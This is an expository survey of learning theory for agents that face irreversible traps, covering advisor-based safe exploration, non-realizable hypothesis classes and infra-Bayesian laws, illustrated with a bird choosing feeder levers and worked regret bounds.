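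A Bayes-optimal agent can avoid this because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example that also works for a bird with γ = 0.9. An old lever always has a loss of 0.5. A new lever has a loss of 1 until it starts working, in some unknown round, and no loss from then on. It works from round 0 with probability 1/4 and never works with probability 1/2. If the bird tries the new lever in round 0 and stays only if it works, the expected loss is 0.4125, which is less than 0.5, so the test is worthwhile. If the bird tries again in round 100 and the lever still doesn't work, the probability that it ever will is only 1/103. Another test would have an expected loss of at least 0.544, so the bird should stop testing for good.

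This bird misses out if the lever starts working in round 200. But for an agent that faces real dangers, an occasional missed opportunity seems a minor loss compared with certain destruction. Cohen and colleagues conclude that research on safe exploration needs a different goal from asymptotic optimality.

### Asking an advisor

Kosoy's 2019 result keeps the original benchmark and allows traps, but gives the agent an advisor. In each round, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor. The advisor's action affects the environment as usual, and the agent sees both the action and the next state.

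The advisor must satisfy two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that does lasting damage, meaning one that raises the lowest achievable long-run loss.
- It takes a Blackwell optimal action with a probability greater than some fixed ε.

An advisor can meet these conditions without being good at the task. In a bandit, no action does lasting damage, so an advisor that picks levers at random qualifies if ε is small enough. If the agent always delegated to this advisor, its regret would never vanish, so the agent has to do better than its advisor.

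The agent starts with a finite list of N equally likely hypotheses. Each specifies both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The agent then uses a cautious form of posterior sampling:

1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the current probabilities, and adopts a Blackwell optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the present state according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent acts. If even one hypothesis gives the action a probability of zero, the agent delegates.
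3. After each round, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and the advisor's action if there was one. It then removes every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
4. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check for the rest of the interval, and delegates when there are none.

The check works because the advisor never does lasting damage, so any action it might take is safe. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, every action that passes the check is therefore safe.

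The method solves the feeder with the red and green levers. Suppose the bird's keeper is the advisor and always uses the good lever. If the bird samples the hypothesis that red is good, it wants to step on the red lever. But under the other hypothesis the keeper would never use the red lever, so the bird delegates. The keeper's choice reveals which lever is good, so the bird has no regret after a single request.

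Requests become rare because the agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses make different predictions about what the advisor might do. It therefore expects to gain information of at least order η·ε from each request. The agent lacks only ln N units of information at the start, so the expected number of requests is at most about ln N/(η·ε), apart from the cases where the agent has removed the true hypothesis.

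The bound on regret, averaged over the hypotheses, is the sum of four terms, up to a constant factor:

- η·N, for the risk of removing the true hypothesis.
- t/T, for recoverable mistakes between intervals, where t is the average over hypotheses of the slope that measures the cost of a recoverable mistake.
- √((1 − γ)·T·ln N/η), for following wrong hypotheses while learning.
- (1 − γ)·T·(ln N/η²)·(1/ε + A), for requests, where A is the number of actions.

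Lowering the threshold η reduces the first term and lengthening the interval T reduces the second, but both changes raise the last two. Kosoy balances the terms by making η proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so that all four fall as (1 − γ)^(1/4). The agent then makes on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4) requests, which is about 100 at an effective horizon of 100 million rounds if all constants are set to 1.

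The limit on requests holds only with high probability. With the same constants and horizon, the probability of more than 10,000 requests is at most 0.02. Half of this bound accounts for the risk that the agent removes the true hypothesis, after which nothing limits the number of requests.

The result applies only to finitely many hypotheses, each with finitely many states and actions, and the policy must be chosen for a particular γ. The bound for each individual environment also grows as N^(3/2). Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and 3 actions, with ε = 0.1 and t = 90 as in the two-state feeder. Even if the unknown constant were 1, the bound would guarantee regret below 0.01 only at horizons above about 3 · 10¹⁷ rounds.

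Safety also depends entirely on the advisor's first condition. If the keeper jams the feeder by accident once in 10,000 rounds, a correct hypothesis about the keeper gives that fatal action a positive probability, so the action can pass the check.

### Mentors in larger environments

Later work allows many more environments, but mostly compares the agent with its advisor instead of the best policy. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which can face any computable environment. It is more likely to defer to a mentor when it expects to gain more information from deferring. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers tends to zero.

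The mentor has to take actions, not just veto dangerous plans. Cohen and colleagues argue that people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complex and unfamiliar, and may not be able to recognise the danger if someone proposed them. An agent that left exploration to such a person would probably avoid those sequences too.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) requires the total probability of catastrophe to tend to zero, not just the average per round. An agent that takes a 0.001 risk of catastrophe every round has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

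The agent in this model can transfer what it learns between similar situations. If the mentor's action was good in one situation, it is nearly as good in a similar one, with an error at most proportional to the distance between them. But Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never causes one.

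A positive result holds when the mentor's behaviour follows a rule simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. For example, a keeper might use the red lever below a certain temperature and the green one above it. If temperatures vary randomly enough, the bird can learn the threshold, and both its additional risk compared with the keeper and the share of rounds in which it asks for help tend to zero. An adversary who chose every temperature could prevent this by always picking one the bird was still unsure about.

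The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. Kosoy's method relies on a finite state space, but a real agent may never see exactly the same state twice. However, regret in the 2025 paper is relative to the mentor, so a mediocre mentor sets a low standard, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best policy even if its advisor is mediocre.

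Learning also becomes very slow when many numbers are needed to describe a situation. With n numbers, the bound on regret over T rounds grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), or T^(−1/(2n+2)) per round on average. Ignoring constants, the per-round bound falls below 0.01 after 100 million rounds for n = 1, but only after 10⁴⁴ rounds for n = 10.

### Proposals that need no advisor

In 2023, Kosoy proposed several other lines of research on traps. In one, an agent would take only actions it knows to be safe and gradually discover more of them. With a rich prior, the agent could identify new safe actions only approximately, and Kosoy expects that guaranteeing optimal risk-taking would be computationally intractable.

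Bayes-optimal policies are hard to compute, especially when there are traps, so Kosoy suggests looking for approximations that achieve a guaranteed share of the improvement a Bayes-optimal policy makes over a fixed baseline. An agent might also improve its planning by running programs and learning from their results, since running most programs does no irreversible harm. A bird that could simulate feeders this way might make better choices under its prior, but it could not learn from computation whether it was in R or G.

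## Environments outside the hypothesis class

All the guarantees so far assume a realizable setting, in which the true environment belongs to the hypothesis class. This rarely holds outside mathematics. A real bird's surroundings include the weather, cats and other birds, and no list of hypotheses that its brain could hold would describe them exactly.

The problem gets worse when the environment contains the agent itself or others like it. An agent can't simulate a process that takes more computation than the agent has, and a world that includes the agent is such a process. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) calls this limit irreflexivity. Two agents therefore can't both have perfect models of each other, since each would then have a perfect model of itself. Matolcsi adds that an agent with a perfect model of itself could look up its own next action and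 do the opposite, which is a contradiction.

A commenter on Gelb's post objected that an agent may be able to identify the right hypothesis without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to every network of points. The number is either the size of the largest group in which all points are connected to each other, or the size of the largest group in which no two points are connected. Both numbers are infeasible to compute for large networks. Yet an agent can find out which rule is true by asking for the number assigned to a network of ten points that are all connected to each other, because the answer is 10 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The reply was that such cases are rare, and that a class that people can write down and an agent can feasibly learn is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. Even in the example, knowing the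 right rule is of little use to an agent that can't compute what it implies.

An incomplete class is sometimes harmless. Suppose a bird assumes that a lever has a fixed, unknown probability of giving seeds, with all values equally likely. After s successes in n tries, it expects seeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the lever alternates between seeds and no seeds, this estimate tends to 1/2, the best approximation in the class. But suppose the lever gives seeds once, fails twice, gives seeds four times, fails eight times, and so on. At the end of each run, the bird then gives a probability of about 2/3 to a result that never occurs in the next run, and its estimate never converges.

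### Low regret that guarantees nothing

One might hope that a policy that learns a broad class also behaves sensibly outside it. Matolcsi gives a counterexample, which we can restate for a bird. A feeder has a full lever that always gives seeds and an empty lever that never does, and the bird knows which is which. In each round the weather is either calm (0) or stormy (1), which makes no difference to the bird's loss. The hypothesis class contains only bandits, so each lever comes with a fixed probability of storms. The bird follows this policy:

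- Use the empty lever as long as the weather has run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.
- After the first break in this pattern, use the full lever forever.

If storms occur at random in half of all rounds, the pattern survives k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ. The bird's expected regret is therefore

(1 − γ) · (1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2),

which is 0.0198 at γ = 0.99. Matolcsi describes this as the worst bandit for the policy when γ is close to 1. In fact a 27% chance of storms is slightly worse, with a regret of 0.0214, but this hardly matters. In no bandit does the bird waste more than about 2.2 rounds on average, so its regret vanishes as γ approaches 1 and it learns the class.

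If the weather actually alternates, the bird uses the empty lever forever, and its regret is 1, the highest possible value, at every γ.

The bird may still do badly if the weather is slightly noisy. Its policy could also allow up to √n repeats in n rounds, or 100 repeats in 10,000 rounds. Random weather with equal chances would produce about 5,000 repeats, so the policy still has very low regret in that bandit.

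A policy that learns a broader class can still fail in environments outside that class. For example, a policy that learns all finite communicating POMDPs can't fail on alternating weather, because a two-state POMDP can produce it. But no finite POMDP produces storms in exactly the rounds whose numbers are square-free (not divisible by any square above 1), so a policy can learn the class and still fail on that sequence. Vanishing regret constrains a policy only after histories that some environment in the class makes reasonably likely. The remaining histories can include very regular ones that a real environment might well produce.

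Matolcsi concedes that the policy is contrived. The explore-then-commit bird, for example, ignores the weather and would do well here. The example shows that a regret bound can't rule out this kind of failure, but it is no evidence that ordinary learning algorithms fail this way.

### Would a Bayes-optimal agent do better?

A Bayes-optimal bird avoids this mistake if it is certain that its actions don't affect the weather. Suppose at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite run of weather a positive probability. Switching from the empty lever to the full one after any run then lowers the bird's expected loss, so it never uses the empty lever.

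This argument fails if the bird also considers hypotheses in which its actions do affect the weather. In another of Matolcsi's examples, a stormy round brings a loss of 10, a calm round brings no loss, and using the empty lever adds 1. The bird's actions don't affect the weather, but the calm and stormy rounds happen to spell out a message in Morse code. The message says that the bird's actions haven't mattered so far, but that if it uses the empty lever until round 1,000, it will get 1,000 calm rounds. The bird complies and gets nothing for it. A new message then promises 10,000 calm rounds if the bird uses the empty lever until round 10,000, and so on.

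Suppose that, for each n, the bird has a hypothesis that messages appear until round 10ⁿ and that the last promise is true. Suppose also that all its other hypotheses make such messages extremely unlikely. After a few repetitions of a message, the bird may then give the message's promise a probability of at least 1/2, even though the earlier promises were false. None of these hypotheses contains a trap, because the effects of each promise end after finitely many rounds. The class is learnable, but it doesn't include the environment in which the promises keep turning out to be false.

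Matolcsi estimates how long the bird goes on complying by comparing a loss of 1 in round t with a saving of 10 in round 10t, which the bird expects with probability 1/2. Complying is worthwhile if 5 · γ⁹ᵗ is greater than 1, so the bird stops after about (ln 5)/9, or 0.18, of an effective horizon. Those rounds carry 16% of the weight, so its regret is about 0.16 however close γ is to 1. (Scaling the losses to the range from 0 to 1 would make this 0.015, which still doesn't vanish.)

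The post also describes the agent as choosing the worse action "for most of its life", which doesn't follow from this estimate. That description would be true if the promises came faster. If each deadline were twice the previous one, the saving would come in round 2t, and the bird would comply for 1.6 effective horizons, which carry 80% of the weight.

### Predicting the regular part of a sequence

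The bird's prior is as contrived as the policy in the first example. Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting sequences of bits, uses a more natural prior. It assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the bits so far, and halves that weight for each extra bit of program length. If a computable distribution generates the sequence, the method's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

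Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied prediction when only part of the sequence is computable. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, but the odd bits follow no computable pattern. The pattern in the even bits is easy to learn, but the usual theorem doesn't apply because no program generates the whole sequence.

Whether the method learns a computable rule that predicts some of the bits and is never wrong depends on normalisation. Some programs stop producing bits, so the method gives some probability to the sequence ending. Normalisation removes this probability and rescales the rest. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised version learns every such rule, in the sense that its probability for the correct bit tends to 1 wherever the rule makes a prediction. Without normalisation, there are sequences of repeated bits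 on which this probability doesn't tend to 1.

The proof concerns the programs that agree with the sequence so far but get the next predicted bit wrong. Cutting each of them off at the moment it contradicts the rule turns it into a program that prints one finite string and stops. As the sequence grows, the combined weight of such programs becomes negligible compared with that of the programs that continue correctly. The last step relies on an unpublished result by other mathematicians, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) report in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that they couldn't find a public version of it.

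They give a different proof, which also shows how quickly the errors shrink. The squares of the errors have a finite sum, although the bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the rule. The errors themselves can have an infinite sum, which rules out a bound that Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for. But the sum of the errors over the first N bits grows no faster than about (log N)², so the average error per bit tends to zero. If an agent's loss were its prediction error on these bits, its discounted average loss would also tend to zero as γ approached 1.

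Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the method also learns random patterns, such as even bits that are 0 with probability 0.8. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a modified predictor with access to a reflective oracle does learn them. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that use the same oracle. It may answer at random when any definite answer would create a contradiction.

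Kusum's proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever the rule makes a prediction and copies the predictor's probabilities everywhere else. With the oracle, this hypothesis belongs to the class over which the predictor averages, so the predictor can do worse than it by only a fixed total amount, however long the sequence. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no access to its own probabilities in this way, so the proof doesn't settle the original question.

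Prediction is also easier than action. Matolcsi is unsure whether an agent that chose its actions with a Solomonoff prior would learn to use the full lever whenever the weather doesn't depend on its choice. A predictor misled into expecting calm weather makes a few errors, but an agent may give up thousands of meals in the hope of a large reward.

### Allowing for the distance to the class

One way to extend the regret criterion is to let the guarantee weaken as the truth gets further from the class. Learning theorists call a guarantee agnostic if it doesn't assume that the class contains the truth. Let ν be the true environment and μ a member of the class, and let D be the largest difference between the expected L_γ of any one policy in ν and in μ. Then

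ER(π, ν, L_γ) ≤ ER(π, μ, L_γ) + 2D.

One D bounds how much worse the policy π can do in ν than in μ, and the other bounds how much better the best policy can do in ν than in μ. If π learns the class, the first term goes to zero, so the regret is eventually at most about 2D.

D tends to grow with the horizon, because small errors accumulate. If the probabilities in μ are off by at most 0.0001 in every round, D is at most 0.1 at an effective horizon of 1,000 rounds. At 10,000 rounds the same calculation gives a limit of 1, which D can never exceed anyway. For alternating weather, the bound is already useless at γ = 0.99. The bird that uses the empty lever while the pattern lasts has an expected loss of 1 under alternating weather and 0.02 under random weather with equal chances, so D is at least 0.98.

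Bounds on hindsight regret are also agnostic. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes low hindsight regret as a relatively modest goal that is achievable even when rewards depend on the history in an arbitrary way. Low hindsight regret rules out the bird's mistake, since the full lever would have been better in every round, but it still permits always defecting against tit-for-tat.

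### Laws in place of environments

Infra-Bayesianism changes the hypotheses instead. Each hypothesis is a law, which is a set of permitted environments. A law can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, the law "every second round is calm" permits any weather in the other rounds. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) used such sets for prediction, as a compromise between assuming that a known class contains the truth and assuming nothing.

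The agent has no probabilities for the environments within a law. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Instead of averaging, the agent judges each policy by its loss in the worst permitted environment. The infra-Bayesian regret of a policy π under a law Θ is

R(π, Θ, L_γ) = max over μ in Θ of E[L_γ | π, μ] − min over π* of (max over μ in Θ of E[L_γ | π*, μ]).

The first term is the policy's worst-case loss under the law, and the second is the lowest worst-case loss any policy can achieve. If the law permits only one environment, this is ordinary expected regret.

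Aryal and colleagues test their infra-Bayesian agent on a simple law. Lever 1 gives seeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and Lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change every round, perhaps chosen by an adversary. The levers' worst-case losses are 0.7 and 0.6, so the best policy always uses Lever 2. A bird that tosses a coin to choose a lever has a worst-case loss of 0.65, and so an infra-Bayesian regret of 0.05.

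The agent stays with Lever 2 even if Lever 1 has given more seeds for a long time, because an adversary could be luring it away. It may miss 0.3 portions per round as a result, while a Bayesian agent that was wrongly certain that Lever 1 was better could miss up to 0.5. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities would also choose Lever 2. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a bad prior more than a general advantage over Bayesian agents.

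A bet in Gelb's post is a stronger argument for laws. An agent called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one of them, and the other player can bet on the answer or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answers don't influence the truth, expects to win 5 cents on average. But Omega knows the true answers and can predict Bob's. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents on average.

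Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a law that fixes the probabilities of the answers but permits Omega to choose the question in any way. However she bets, the law permits an environment in which she loses money on average, so she declines to bet. She doesn't need a model of how Omega makes its predictions.

### The same limit for laws

The third part of Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (August 2025) rebuilds the theory of regret and learnability for laws. It uses credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that contain all their limits and all mixtures of their members. Including the mixtures doesn't change the worst case, because a mixture's expected loss lies between the expected losses of its parts.

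Most of the earlier arguments still work. If two policies agree for the first n rounds, their worst-case losses also differ by at most γⁿ, so a best policy exists for each law. The definition of learnability is the same, except that infra-Bayesian regret must now tend to 0 under every law in the class as γ approaches 1. This regret also lies between 0 and 1 when the losses do, so the proofs about countable classes and non-dogmatic priors apply unchanged, as Matolcsi points out.

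Bandits in which a law limits the probabilities for each lever are always learnable. The bird can use the lever with the best record and explore less and less often. Suppose one lever has a worst-case loss of 0.6, the lowest of any lever. Its average loss can't stay above 0.6 for long, whatever an adversary does within the law. The bird will prefer another lever only if that lever's record is at least as good, so the bird's long-run loss is at most 0.6, even if the adversary knows its policy.

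Matolcsi reports that Kosoy has proved a similar result for finite POMDPs with laws, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does. Laws don't solve the problem of traps, because each single environment is also a law, so the feeder with the red and green levers remains unlearnable.

### Testing laws on the alternating weather

If the true environment obeys a law Θ, a policy's expected loss is at most the lowest worst-case loss under Θ plus the policy's infra-Bayesian regret. This bound doesn't require a complete description of the environment, but its value depends on how closely Θ fits the environment.

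Suppose again that a storm causes a loss of 10 and the empty lever a loss of 1, and that each law in the class only limits the probability of a storm in every round. Matolcsi shows that the bird can still use the empty lever for as long as the weather alternates. If the limit is at most 0.99, alternating weather is unlikely to last, and the extra loss is at most (1 − γ²)/(1 − 0.99γ²), which is about 0.02 at γ = 0.9999 and tends to zero. If the limit is higher, an adversary can cause a loss of more than 9.9 per round with nearly constant storms, while alternating the weather to fool the bird would cause an average loss of only 6. The adversary therefore prefers storms, and the bird's mistake doesn't raise its worst-case loss.

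Adding the law "every second round is calm" to the class solves the problem. The worst-case loss is 5 per round for a bird that always uses the full lever and 6 for the bird that fails on alternating weather. The second bird now has a regret of 1 on this scale, so it no longer learns the class.

A law can help even if it doesn't fit exactly. Square-free numbers make up 6/π², or about 60.8%, of all whole numbers, so storms in those rounds cause an average loss of 6.08. Matolcsi considers a law that requires calm in every fourth and every ninth round and permits anything in the others. Under this law, an adversary can cause an average loss of 6.67 with storms alone, but 7.08 with the square-free pattern if the bird responds by using the empty lever. A policy that always fails on this pattern therefore has a regret of at least 0.41.

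The bound still allows the bird to use the empty lever in up to 59% of rounds, because its total loss must not exceed 6.67 in the long run and the storms already account for 6.08. Adding more squares to the law lowers this share, but the law then needs more states to track the round number.

| Rounds that must be calm | States needed | Worst-case loss, full lever | Highest share of rounds on the empty lever |
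|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | 7.50 | 100% |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 36 | 6.67 | 59% |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 900 | 6.40 | 32% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 44,100 | 6.27 | 19% |

The law in the first row gives no protection, because the weather is better than the law's worst case by 1.42 per round, which is more than the bird can waste on the empty lever.

### Unexplained good luck

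Matolcsi illustrates this weakness with a person who has learned that a hot stove always burns. An infra-Bayesian agent expects everything it can't explain to go as badly as its laws permit. If the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, this luck may outweigh the pain of a burn. The regret bound then allows the agent to touch the stove, even though the stove still burns.

Kosoy replied in the comments that an agent might touch the stove to explore, and that any learner must explore. People who experimented with chemicals may also have looked foolish before chemistry led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the story has already explored and been burned many times, so it is odd that a change in the weather cancels the guarantee. Kosoy conceded that the regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove, but said that a natural algorithm that satisfies the bound would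 do it only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile.

Kosoy also looked for a stronger criterion that would forbid it, such as requiring the agent to converge to a policy that is optimal for the true law and stays nearly optimal when one adds a little noise. Kosoy withdrew this idea because several laws can be true of the same environment, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for all of them. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be sure that the stove always burns, because touching it might have some benefit the agent hasn't yet discovered.

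Another possible remedy is to add laws that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi doubts that this works, because each law must specify a period for the average. A law might require at least 35 good rounds in every 100, but longer and longer runs of good and bad rounds would eventually break every law of this kind. Averaging over the agent's whole discounted life would require laws that mention γ. A law might then state that the stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half an effective horizon. Testing this would take the same share of the agent's life at every γ, so the regret from a failed test would never vanish.

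Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees currently provable for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. These guarantees probably require a very broad class of very detailed laws, and he doubts that anyone can say which such class would fit into a realistic agent. Kosoy is more optimistic, and thinks it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and manageable. A Solomonoff prior with limits on computation almost qualifies, failing only because some problems are too hard to compute. Kosoy also takes the success of deep learning in many fields as a sign that such a prior exists. These points support Kosoy's optimism, but they don't yet provide a class of laws for which one could calculate a bound.

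### Bounds and experiments

Kosoy's 2024 thesis studies how fast regret grows in bandits with laws. Each arm has a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The agent doesn't know which credal set each arm has, but it knows the class of possible assignments. In each round the agent picks an arm, and an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set. Regret is the total reward that the best strategy would guarantee in this game, minus the agent's total reward.

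The thesis compares this with ordinary bandits, where a standard method is to pick the arm whose reward could plausibly be the highest. With A arms and rewards between −1 and 1, this method's total regret over N rounds is at most 8√(A·N·ln N) + 3A. For two arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.04 per round. Kosoy adapts the method to credal sets and proves an upper bound on regret for classes with a certain linear structure and lower bounds for special cases. In 2023, Matolcsi reported that Kosoy's then-unpublished bounds for such bandits were similar to the classical ones.

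Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. As a check, they gave it a single ordinary prior and tested it on four two-armed bandits, and its choices exactly matched a Bayesian agent's.

The agent was also tested on Newcomb's problem, in which the environment predicts the agent's policy. The agent can take a closed box, or take both that box and an open one containing $1. The closed box contains $10 if a predictor predicted that the agent would take it alone, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

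The third experiment involves both learning and danger. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

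| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. These figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of disaster each time the agent uses the trapped arm. If that is the setup, the infra-Bayesian agent uses the worse arm in about 99 of 100 rounds in a typical safe world, so it never learns that the better arm is harmless.

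At these stakes, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave more reward would pull that arm only if it assigned a probability below 4% to a risky world. The Bayesian agent therefore needs only a roughly sensible prior to be as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one. The advantage of the infra-Bayesian agent is that its designer doesn't have to supply the probability of a risky world.

Aryal and colleagues note that their agent handles only stateless problems with few hypotheses, and that its regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. In the trap experiment, for example, a bird that never risks testing the better arm loses 0.4 per round in a safe world for as long as it lives.
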